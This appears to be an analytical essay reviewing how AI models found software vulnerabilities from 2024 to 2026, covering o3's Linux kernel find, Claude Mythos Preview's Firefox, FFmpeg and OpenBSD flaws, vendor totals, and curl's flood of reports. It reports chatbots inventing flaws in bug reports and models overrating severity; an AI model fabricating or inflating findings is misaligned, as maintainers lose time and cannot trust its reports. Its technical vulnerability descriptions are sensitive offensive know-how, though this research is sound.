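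River's comparison does not fit the logoff flaw, since Heelan did not know the answer. It fits the known flaw better, but he gave no sign of having adjusted the prompt until it worked. The better criticism is that he included code to a depth of three calls because the known flaw required that much. A tool searching for an unknown flaw could not have chosen the depth that way. The second test removed most of this help, but o3 still had only one small server to search, chosen by a person who had already found flaws there, and one type of flaw to look for.

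A programmer who writes as noperator later built Slice, a tool that uses static analysis to select the code a model will see. It was meant to find the Kerberos flaw as consistently as possible, without prior knowledge of the code base. noperator reports that it succeeded, though the flaw was public by then. Newer models may need less help of this kind. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes a hobbyist who used GPT-5.6 Sol to search code where he had once found a flaw. Within two hours, the model had found a severe new one.

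On Hacker News, Retr0id pointed out that Heelan knew the code very well and so was well placed to tell the real reports from the rest. This is the most serious limit on what the experiment shows, because a novice with the same 100 answers might have sent all the false reports to the kernel developers or missed the true one. Heelan largely agreed, writing that models were not about to replace expert researchers but could make them much more efficient. He never suggested that o3 would help people who couldn't judge its answers.

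### How the find scores

The experiment is stronger evidence than the SQLite find in some respects and weaker in others. Reading 1, that models find no unknown bugs, was already known to be false. But o3 recognized the flaw by reading code, whereas Big Sleep had a crash to guide it.

Reading 3 holds that models find no serious bug in widely used, heavily tested software. Unlike Google's flaw, the kernel flaw was in released software, and attackers could reach it over a network. But Mišetić notes that most Linux distributions did not build ksmbd into the kernel or did not enable it by default, so although Linux is widely used, it is doubtful that this server was. Later finds also suggest that nobody had searched ksmbd thoroughly. In May 2026 *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* reported that a team of agents had found two more flaws there, both open to attackers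 without a login. A strict scorer could therefore still leave reading 3 open in May 2025, though with less reason than in November 2024.

There are finally some numbers for assessing reading 4, that models do not find such bugs reliably or cheaply enough to matter. o3 was unreliable in any single run, but with repeated runs, a small piece of code and an expert to read the output, using it was probably worth the money. Heelan thought so too.

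He had been building such tools himself, so his view of the earlier period is worth as much as his result. He wrote that there had been hints of potential since GPT-4, but that results on real problems "have never quite lived up to the hope or the hype". He thought o3 was the first model whose chance of a correct answer was high enough to justify the effort. He therefore agreed with much of what the skeptics had said under reading 4 about the models of 2023 and 2024, but thought it no longer applied. He also wrote that o3 had a "reasonable chance" of solving, or helping to solve, a problem that fits in 10,000 lines. His own figures support this only if the user is willing to run the model many times.

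### What Heelan has reported since

Eight months later, Heelan (2026) reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 had also found an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Most of the post is about a separate experiment in which agents wrote attacks for that flaw.

By then he was less cautious. He wrote that people could already trade tokens for real results in both finding and exploiting flaws, and he cited similar reports from OpenAI's own bug-hunting project, Aardvark. In his exploit experiments, the limit had eventually been his budget, not the models. He expected a group's capacity for such work to soon depend on how many tokens it could process, not on how many hackers it employed. For any task, this requires an agent that can search for solutions without human help and a quick, accurate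 way to check them. The o3 experiment had met neither condition, because o3 had no tools and Heelan checked its answers himself.

He added that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, so his results did not prove that the same agents would succeed on those. He also thought that contest tasks, synthetic tests and old vulnerabilities were poor evidence of whether models could find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He urged AI companies and the government institutes to run their agents on software such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many successes they had. He wrote that even a result of zero would be useful if the number of tokens was very large.

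## Discoveries since mid-2025

Anthropic published results for Firefox within two months of Heelan's appeal in January 2026, and by November it had counted 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source programs. Google, OpenAI and several smaller companies also announced discoveries. The SQLite and kernel flaws were therefore not isolated cases, but the totals are hard to compare because some cover suspected flaws and others cover reports, repairs or CVE numbers.

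### Google and OpenAI in 2025

Google's *A summer of security* (July 2025) describes another SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found, CVE-2025-6965. A query with more sums, averages and similar terms than SQLite had columns for could corrupt memory. Unlike the 2024 flaw, this one was in released versions. Big Sleep located it after Google's threat analysts saw signs that attackers knew of a flaw in SQLite and might soon use it. This was a strong hint, but SQLite's developers did not know about the flaw, so the find still counts as novel. Google's public tracker of Big Sleep's reports later passed 70 entries, though maintainers may not have accepted every report.

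In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that writes security fixes. It had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers reviewed each one before sending it. Some of the fixes rewrote old code to rule out a whole type of mistake, so not all 72 count as discoveries.

OpenAI announced Aardvark later that month. It ran on GPT-5, read a project's code, tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and proposed a repair. OpenAI did not say how many flaws it had reported to open-source projects, but ten had CVE numbers. Those ten are firmer evidence of discovery than the larger totals for Big Sleep and CodeMender, because somebody had to accept each one as a vulnerability.

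### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it claimed that the model had found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic's testers gave the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers on an isolated machine, but no special instructions for using them. A member of the team or an outsider then checked each flaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic concentrated on severe memory errors.

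These checks do not show how many of the 500 the maintainers accepted. Two weeks later, a contributor to Openwall's security mailing list found the fixes for three of the flaws Anthropic had described, in the smart-card software OpenSC, the image library CGIF and the document processor Ghostscript. None seemed to have a CVE number, and Ghostscript's developers had not yet released their fix. The flaws were evidently real, since the developers had changed their code, but anyone counting CVE numbers would have missed them.

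The evidence from Firefox is better. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, first had Opus 4.6 reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did well, but it might have seen some of them in training, so they asked it to find new ones in the current version. After twenty minutes it reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw before the team reported it. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

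Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have no security impact. The search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. Over two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic later described all 112 reports as true positives, which is correct if the term means a real bug, but only about a fifth were vulnerabilities. The rest don't count against the model, since Mozilla had asked for them. The search's precision could reasonably be given as 100% or about 20%, depending on whether all real bugs count or only vulnerabilities.

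### Claude Mythos Preview and Firefox 150

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that only about 50 organizations got access, through a program called Project Glasswing. Mozilla tried an early version, and two weeks after the announcement it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had found.

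Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 flaws rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as a memory error that AddressSanitizer reports, and generally does not build an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the flaw. A single high-rated flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a restricted process.

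The CVE count is almost useless for measuring this work, because Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff report under shared numbers. Firefox 150 had three such numbers, covering 316 bugs in all. Those bugs include the 271, along with flaws that Mozilla found with fuzzers, by hand or with other models. Someone comparing AI companies by CVE count would credit this search with three at most.

Mozilla's engineers contributed much to the result. They built a harness on top of their fuzzing system, chose which files and functions to search, and gave each job its own virtual machine and a single target file. The model had to write a test that demonstrated the flaw, and other parts of the system removed duplicates and sent the results to the people responsible for the code. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. In earlier years, Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 for code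 audits and found some promise, but too many false positives to expand the work. That experience supports what Anley and Trail of Bits concluded in 2023, and it comes from an organization that later became enthusiastic about using models for this work.

This is the best confirmed of the large totals, because Mozilla counted and fixed the flaws itself. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it wasn't neutral, but a browser maker gains little by exaggerating the number of flaws in its own product.

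The Firefox flaws also refute reading 3, that models find no serious bug in widely used, heavily tested software. One flaw was in the code for WebAssembly, a format for running fast programs in a browser. A wrong comparison could make the compiler skip the step that fills a new object with valid data, which might let an attacker read and write memory. Researchers inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed this code extensively. By a lenient standard, the SQLite flaw of July 2025 had already refuted reading 3, but a strict standard would put the date at May 2026, when Mozilla published these details.

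### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video that nearly every major video service uses. Researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing such libraries. The flaw was in the decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. It stemmed from a mistake made in 2003 and had been exploitable since 2010.

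An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, each a run of small blocks of pixels. When the decoder smooths the edge between two blocks, it sometimes has to check whether they belong to the same slice. It does this with a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame. Each table entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits, and the decoder sets no lower limit on how high it can go.

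Before decoding starts, the program fills the table with the value 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. If one does, its number matches the marker, and the decoder treats an empty position as a real block and writes outside its allocated memory. The marker dates from 2003, when the developers added the H.264 decoder, and a 2010 reorganization of the code made the mistake dangerous.

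Random changes to normal video files are very unlikely to produce a frame with so many slices, which probably explains why years of fuzzing missed the flaw. Mozilla lists a similar flaw in Firefox that fuzzers also missed for years, in which a very large number of table rows overflowed a 16-bit field. In both cases the code ran constantly and failed only for a number that nobody had tried. A person or a model reading the code can see that one number is 16 bits wide and the other 32.

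For this search, Mythos Preview ran in a simple harness. It first ranked a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then each took one file, starting with the highest ranks, and were essentially prompted to find a vulnerability. They could read the code, run the program and use a debugger. A final agent judged whether each report was real and important. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It also found flaws in the decoders for other formats, and FFmpeg's developers fixed three of these additional flaws in version 8.1.

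The 16-year-old flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Anthropic's own researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. It also does not refute the strong version of reading 2, which compares the model with what existing tools could have found, because a fuzzer built to produce extreme slice counts would have triggered the flaw.

The same search method found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Its network code checked the end of a range of received data but not the start. This was harmless by itself, but combined with an arithmetic overflow it let an attacker crash a machine over the network by making the kernel write to a null address. Apparently the attacker could do nothing more. By the definition of "serious" used here, the Firefox flaws are therefore better counterexamples to reading 3 than either of these old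 bugs.

### From suspected flaws to repairs

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of the severe ones and judged 1,587 to be real. Anthropic's public dashboard that day showed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to Openwall's list.

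Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) now counts the flaws found by all its Claude models. By 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates, of which the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. The program had produced 230 CVE numbers and 503 advisories on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code. These two counts can overlap because one flaw can have both a CVE number and an advisory.

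None of the larger figures is a count of confirmed new vulnerabilities. A candidate is any unreviewed crash or suspected flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the true-positive rate to include flaws that turn out to be already known and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 629 patches are therefore the best measure of confirmation, though they certainly undercount the real flaws because volunteers need time to write repairs.

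The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure: the usual 90-day disclosure period had hardly begun, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and others had no capacity left. The first reason explains much less of the gap between reported and patched flaws in November.

### Finds by other teams in 2026

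On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation announced two critical memory-handling flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind around 70% of websites. They could let a remote attacker take control of a server. According to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), the security firm Calif found them in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently days later with Gemini 4 Argon.

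Both groups were professionals, and the idea was not entirely new. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, writes that people suggested in 2004 that such attacks were possible but could not produce a working one. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that experts had known about this type of flaw for decades but thought it too difficult to exploit. The models therefore contributed partly by showing that a neglected suspicion was right. The PHP Foundation confirmed the flaws, which were more serious than any of the earlier finds.

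AI Central also reports that an agent from the startup Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software, and that attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure. In June another startup, depthfirst, reported finding 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg, some dating to 2003, with about $1,000 of computing.

The best example of a maintainer's own assessment comes from radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs. In *Myths in R2Land*, its main developer, who writes as pancake (2026), describes signing up for a free scanning service that Anthropic had opened to open-source projects. Two weeks later he received 372 reports with inputs that reproduced the crashes, and he spotted no false positives. He had already fixed everything that OpenAI's tools had found earlier in the year. The code has over a million lines and one main maintainer, so it is easier to find bugs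 in than Firefox, but he had used fuzzing and static analysis on it for years.

| Date | Model or agent, and target | Claimed | Confirmed by maintainers | CVE numbers | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2025 | Big Sleep, SQLite and others | Over 70 tracker entries | SQLite flaw; no overall total | CVE-2025-6965 and others | Analysts' tip on SQLite |
| October 2025 | CodeMender, open-source projects | 72 repairs | 72 repairs contributed | No total | Researchers reviewed every repair |
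| October 2025 | Aardvark, open-source projects | No total | No total | 10 | OpenAI reported the flaws |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, open-source projects | Over 500 | No total | No total | Staff or outsiders checked each flaw |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6, Firefox | 112 reports | 22 vulnerabilities | 22 | Staff checked the early finds, Mozilla sorted the rest |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Part of 3 shared numbers | Mozilla built the harness and chose the code |
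| June 2026 | depthfirst's agent, FFmpeg | 21 | No total | No total | Not described |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, PHP | 2 | 2 | No total | Two professional teams |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's scanner, radare2 | 372 | No false positives spotted | No total | Maintainer requested the scan |
| To November 2026 | Claude models, 680 open-source projects | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reported | 629 patched | 230 | Six firms reviewed 6,376 |

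### Companies that report on their own products

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell the models whose discoveries they announce. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) welcomed the discoveries but called something about the data "fishy", because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic would not release details.

Anthropic replies that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding instead, a short code computed from the full text. When it later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the text since publishing the hash, but not that the finding is correct.

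Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the published record for the security firm VulnCheck about five months after the program began. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger also included 245 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, which Garrity took as a reason to question the high true-positive rate. He also pointed to curl, where one of five reported flaws had proved to be a vulnerability.

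The withdrawals are weaker evidence than he thought, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when it edits the details, which produces a new hash. The mismatch between 421 and 202 is harder to dismiss. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated one another. It deserves credit for the correction, but maintainers had already received the duplicates.

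Severity ratings show the clearest bias. In April Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May the reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62% of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The samples differ, so the decline may not be as steep as it looks, but the number of flaws counted as "critical" depends on who rated them.

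These objections mostly concern the totals. They do not touch Mozilla's count, the PHP advisory or pancake's test of his own 372 reports.

### How often the models fail

Heelan published his failures along with his successes, but few of the companies have done the same. Nobody outside Google knows how many programs Big Sleep searched without finding any flaws. OpenAI published the share of known and planted flaws that Aardvark caught in its tests, but that figure doesn't measure how often searches of real software find nothing.

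Anthropic has published more than the others. For OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost around $500, not counting review. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. They did not say how many other runs examined the same file and missed the flaw, so a hit rate like Heelan's cannot be calculated.

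Automatic checks have made false positives a smaller problem for memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues had seen none in FFmpeg. Less is known about missed flaws, since a search reveals only what it finds. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the flaws in Firefox. It also reported a kind of failure that companies seldom mention. Its logs contained many attempts to break out of the browser's restricted process by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. For reading 4, the costs are now low enough to matter to a large software maker, but the reliability of any single search is still unknown.

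### Smaller models shown the right code

Some critics argue that smaller, cheaper models can do most of what Mythos Preview did, because they recognize the same bugs when shown the relevant code. This may be true of many of the bugs. For example, the mismatch between 16 and 32 bits in FFmpeg's decoder is not hard to see once a reader has the right 50 lines and a hint that the table matters.

But most of the work in finding such a flaw is choosing which 50 lines to examine. FFmpeg has about 1.5 million lines, so the base-rate problem applies, and a model that wrongly flags even a small share of safe functions would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In Heelan's tests, o3 also found the same flaw much less often when given more code. A fair test would also give the small model the repaired code, as Ullah and colleagues did with older models, to see whether it stops reporting a flaw.

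The critics have a stronger case if a harness passes every function to the small model in turn and automatically checks the flaws it reports. The result from depthfirst suggests that something like this works, although AI Central's comparison with Anthropic's spending is unfair. It compares 21 flaws found for $1,000 with a single H.264 flaw found for $10,000, but Anthropic's $10,000 search found several flaws. In TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, Intruder, another security company, describes how generally available models found an unknown SQL injection flaw in a WordPress plugin without human help. The flaw has a CVE number, and another researcher found it independently. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

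This argument weakens Anthropic's claim to have something unique, but it does not support the older claim that language models cannot find unknown flaws. If it is right, even more models can find them.

### Whether Mythos Preview is above the trend

Some people doubted that these abilities were new before Mythos Preview. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a post on the blog AI Skeptic, said of the 500 flaws found by Opus 4.6 that language models could already find vulnerabilities the previous October. That is correct, since the finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge had found 18 real flaws by August 2025. On this view, Mythos Preview continued a steady improvement, and Anthropic's announcement made it look like a leap.

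Mozilla fixed many more Firefox security bugs in early 2026 than in 2025, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from Mozilla's own work. It fixed 20 to 30 in each month of 2025, between 60 and 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Anthropic compares the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview to the 22 found with Opus 4.6, a more than tenfold increase. Mozilla credits both better models and a much better harness, which it had improved between the two searches. It also found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 in the improved harness.

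Anthropic compared its models using the same method in two experiments. In one, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the testers graded any crash from 1 to 5, where 5 is complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5. In the other experiment, the models tried to build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

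The number of crashes slightly more than doubled, while success at exploitation rose enormously. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change". A skeptic can accept that and still argue that discovery, which the claims of 2023 and 2024 were about, improved at a more ordinary pace. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the crashes at the lowest grades may not be vulnerabilities.

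Other teams' results also suggest that Mythos Preview was not far ahead in discovery. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding bugs, had discovered and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. By October, public models had helped find the PHP flaws.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) overstates how recent this ability is. It claims that computers were "completely incapable" of finding flaws by reasoning about source code a few months earlier, but o3 had done so in the Linux kernel in 2025. It observes more carefully that Mythos Preview had found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla considers this good news because it suggests that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and within human understanding.

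A group of 21 large software makers and open-source projects now reports about 600 severe vulnerabilities in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago, according to Mother Jones. The figures come from Epoch AI, which tracked only these organizations in public vulnerability records to keep out unreliable submissions. Epoch AI is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase, but it does not attribute all of it to that.

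## What software maintainers received: false reports and real ones

Maintainers gain nothing from false reports and lose time refuting them, so their records are a useful check on the AI companies' totals. Daniel Stenberg of curl has published figures on the reports his project receives since January 2024. He sells support for curl, so he has some reason to present it as secure, but he doesn't sell an AI model. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *The pressure* that curl has about 30 billion installations.

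### Invented flaws, 2023 to mid-2025

From 2019 the curl project paid for reports of vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that connects projects with freelance researchers. On 2 January 2024 Stenberg, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, counted 415 reports so far, of which 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other 66% described neither. Bad reports had never been a serious problem because he could usually dismiss them quickly, but those written with AI took longer because they looked competent.

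Stenberg gave two examples of false reports. In autumn 2023 a reporter claimed that the fix for a severe curl flaw had leaked the day before its planned release. The reporter had used Google's chatbot Bard, which had mixed up details of older flaws. The second report, on 28 December, described a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. It was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and found no overflow, so he asked the reporter where it was. The reporter's answers were also invented, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

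His view of the technology was milder than his title suggested. He had not yet seen a good example of someone using AI to find flaws in curl, but he was convinced that better tools would appear, and they later did.

By October 2024, curl's bug bounty had received 477 reports in total, 73 of them confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). Nine of the 62 reports since January were therefore real, about one in seven, as before.

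In 2025 the share fell sharply. On 6 May Stenberg announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would immediately ban anyone who sent "AI slop", his term for AI-written reports of imaginary problems. He also wrote, "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help" (quoted in Willison 2025). That was a fair description of the reports curl had received, but Heelan published his kernel find sixteen days later, which showed that models could do more than those reports suggested.

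*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported about two submissions a week by July, of which about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. The remaining three quarters were neither, so the slop Stenberg could identify explains only part of the decline. He also complained of "human slop", which he often suspected AI had helped to produce.

Three or four members of curl's security team read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. A report therefore took at least an hour and a half of work. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends at least 30 hours reading reports for each real vulnerability, compared with about 10 hours when 15% were real. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

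### Useful reports in the same weeks

On 11 August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw in curl that became CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called it the first accurate report to curl that seemed to have used AI, though he could not tell how much of the work people had done. About three months earlier, in May, he had said that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help.

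In September Joshua Rogers, a researcher the project did not know, reported a mistake in curl's support for Kerberos logins over FTP. Nobody could have exploited it because the feature was already broken for another reason. The project removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, produced mostly with ZeroPath's tool. Stanislav Fort of Aisle reported a vulnerability that the project confirmed, then sent his own lists of suspected problems.

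The lists surprised Stenberg because the curl team already ran several static analyzers and OSS-Fuzz and fixed everything they flagged. The AI tools found a memory leak more than a decade old and telnet code that violated the protocol. Stenberg thought their main advantage was coverage. A conventional analyzer needs a working build, and developers can build curl in countless combinations for different systems and libraries. The AI tools read all the source code without building it. This is further evidence against the weak version of reading 2, but not against the strong one, since someone could have run the old tools on more builds.

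By 17 October 2025 the team had gone through 809 suspected problems from the two tools and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to that day's issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's weekly email. The fixes covered bugs of every kind, and few were vulnerabilities, so the 15% can't be compared directly with the similar rate of confirmed vulnerabilities in earlier reports. About 35% of the 477 earlier reports had been either vulnerabilities or ordinary bugs. By that comparison the tools were noisier than the people who had reported to curl before 2025. The comparison slightly understates the tools' accuracy, because the team rejected many of their findings as too minor to change rather than as wrong.

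Slop reports kept arriving alongside accurate ones. *Daniel's week* of 19 September 2025 mentions two reports whose demonstration code did not use curl, and several highly accurate ones, mostly from Rogers. *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 says that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI tools, while two of that week's six reports were slop.

### Why noise and real finds can rise together

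Language models made both false and real reports easier to produce. Someone with no training can paste code into a chatbot and forward the answer within minutes, and if there is a reward, even a tiny chance of being right makes this worthwhile. A skilled researcher can use a similar model to search far more code than before, discard the mistakes and report the rest. Heelan himself read about 50 useless answers for every good one, work that a reporter who forwards everything leaves to the maintainers.

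The share of valid reports therefore depends heavily on who submits them. Suppose a project receives 70 reports in one year, 10 of them real, and 300 the next year, 15 of them real. The valid share drops from 14% to 5%, even though reporters found 50% more real flaws. As in the benchmarks on rare vulnerable functions, a few real flaws can be hard to find among many false alarms.

At curl, however, the number of valid reports on HackerOne probably fell too. *Daniel's week* of 28 November 2025 counts 86 reports in 2024 and 140 so far in 2025, with slop reports rising from 6 to 28. Almost 13% of reports had been confirmed, apparently in 2024, which would be about 11 vulnerabilities. Stenberg later gave a rate of under 5% for 2025, which would be at most seven of the 140 reports. Most of the useful AI work that year reached curl as bulk lists from a few people, consisting mainly of ordinary bugs.

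One experiment from 2025 shows how much depends on the checking. Romy Haik of the security firm ULTRARED built an automated hacker out of several language models. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, one model kept track of the whole attack. Others under it chose the next step, planned the approach and wrote commands for security tools, and another judged from the output whether the attack had worked. The system found five flaws on a few deliberately vulnerable machines, three of them cross-site scripting, while ULTRARED's conventional scanner found nearly 100.

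Hackaday reports many false positives but gives no rate. The more serious fault was that the system often demonstrated a flaw but did not recognize that it had. In Naptime and Big Sleep, a crash confirmed a flaw, but here another language model judged the results, and it was bad at interpreting them.

The trial is weak evidence about models in general. It tested one harness on planted flaws, and Hackaday called the write-up a disguised advertisement for the scanner. The trial took place at about the same time as Big Sleep's report to curl, which suggests that the quality of the harness mattered at least as much as the date.

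### The end of curl's rewards

On 26 January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the curl project would stop paying for reports at the end of the month. The program had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 and cost over $100,000. He blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who argued at length that a finding was critical but rarely helped to fix it. He also suggested that researchers might have found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would lower the share of valid reports even without AI.

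Judging by HackerOne's figures, curl seems to have been an unusual case. Its volume of reports had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while the numbers for Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid rewards, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but it cannot explain why curl suffered more than the others, since they paid too. People who quoted curl's 5% as typical of AI-assisted bug hunting in 2025 were probably generalizing from one of the worst cases.

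### Accurate reports in large numbers

Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the number of reports dropped substantially after the rewards ended. The project had also moved its reports to GitHub, found the system there inadequate, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026 without rewards. Reports then increased again, but most now described real problems. By early April Stenberg was spending hours a day on them, in what he called a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

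| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 415 | 15% |
| 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 15% |
| 2025, to late November | 140 | Below 5% for the year |
| Spring 2026 | A little over twice the 2025 rate by April | About 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure |

The spring percentage comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes Stenberg's 22 April post of the same name (Stenberg, 2026). Weekly figures varied. In one April week the team confirmed one of seven reports, and many others that spring described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. On 14 May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. Two years earlier, it had taken two months to receive that many.

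When a reader asked why quality had changed suddenly, Stenberg answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the project had stopped paying rewards a month before, which probably drove away some of the worst reporters. That can explain fewer bad reports but not a doubling of the total, so better tools more likely caused the increase.

Other projects' experience supports him on the timing. According to daily.dev, a poll on the social network Mastodon found the same trend in dozens of open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django. These projects had not all changed their rules when curl did. The poll is weak evidence for the kernel because respondents chose to take part and it doesn't include weekly numbers, the share of reports that were valid or a count of duplicates. Mozilla's figures are stronger evidence, and they also show Firefox's security fixes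 rising in early 2026.

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, which kept accepting reports, and he saw no real slowdown there. That autumn he wrote in *Tag Archives*, the security section of his blog, that slop had been "practically gone" since spring. He expected the pause to produce more duplicate reports, because several people would have found the same flaws while they waited. He had also noticed that whenever curl announced fixes, outside researchers used AI to look for similar mistakes nearby, a practice called variant analysis.

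### Bugs that reporters call vulnerabilities

Most of the remaining errors are about how important a flaw is. For example, one of the five flaws reported in the curl scan that Garrity cited proved to be a vulnerability. According to Stenberg's account, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026), Mythos Preview's report had called all five "confirmed". The curl team judged one of the other four to be an ordinary bug and three to be false positives, since curl's documentation already described the behavior in those three. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues. The team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by 12 June 2026 (*Daniel's week*).

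Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with the spring's 15–16%.

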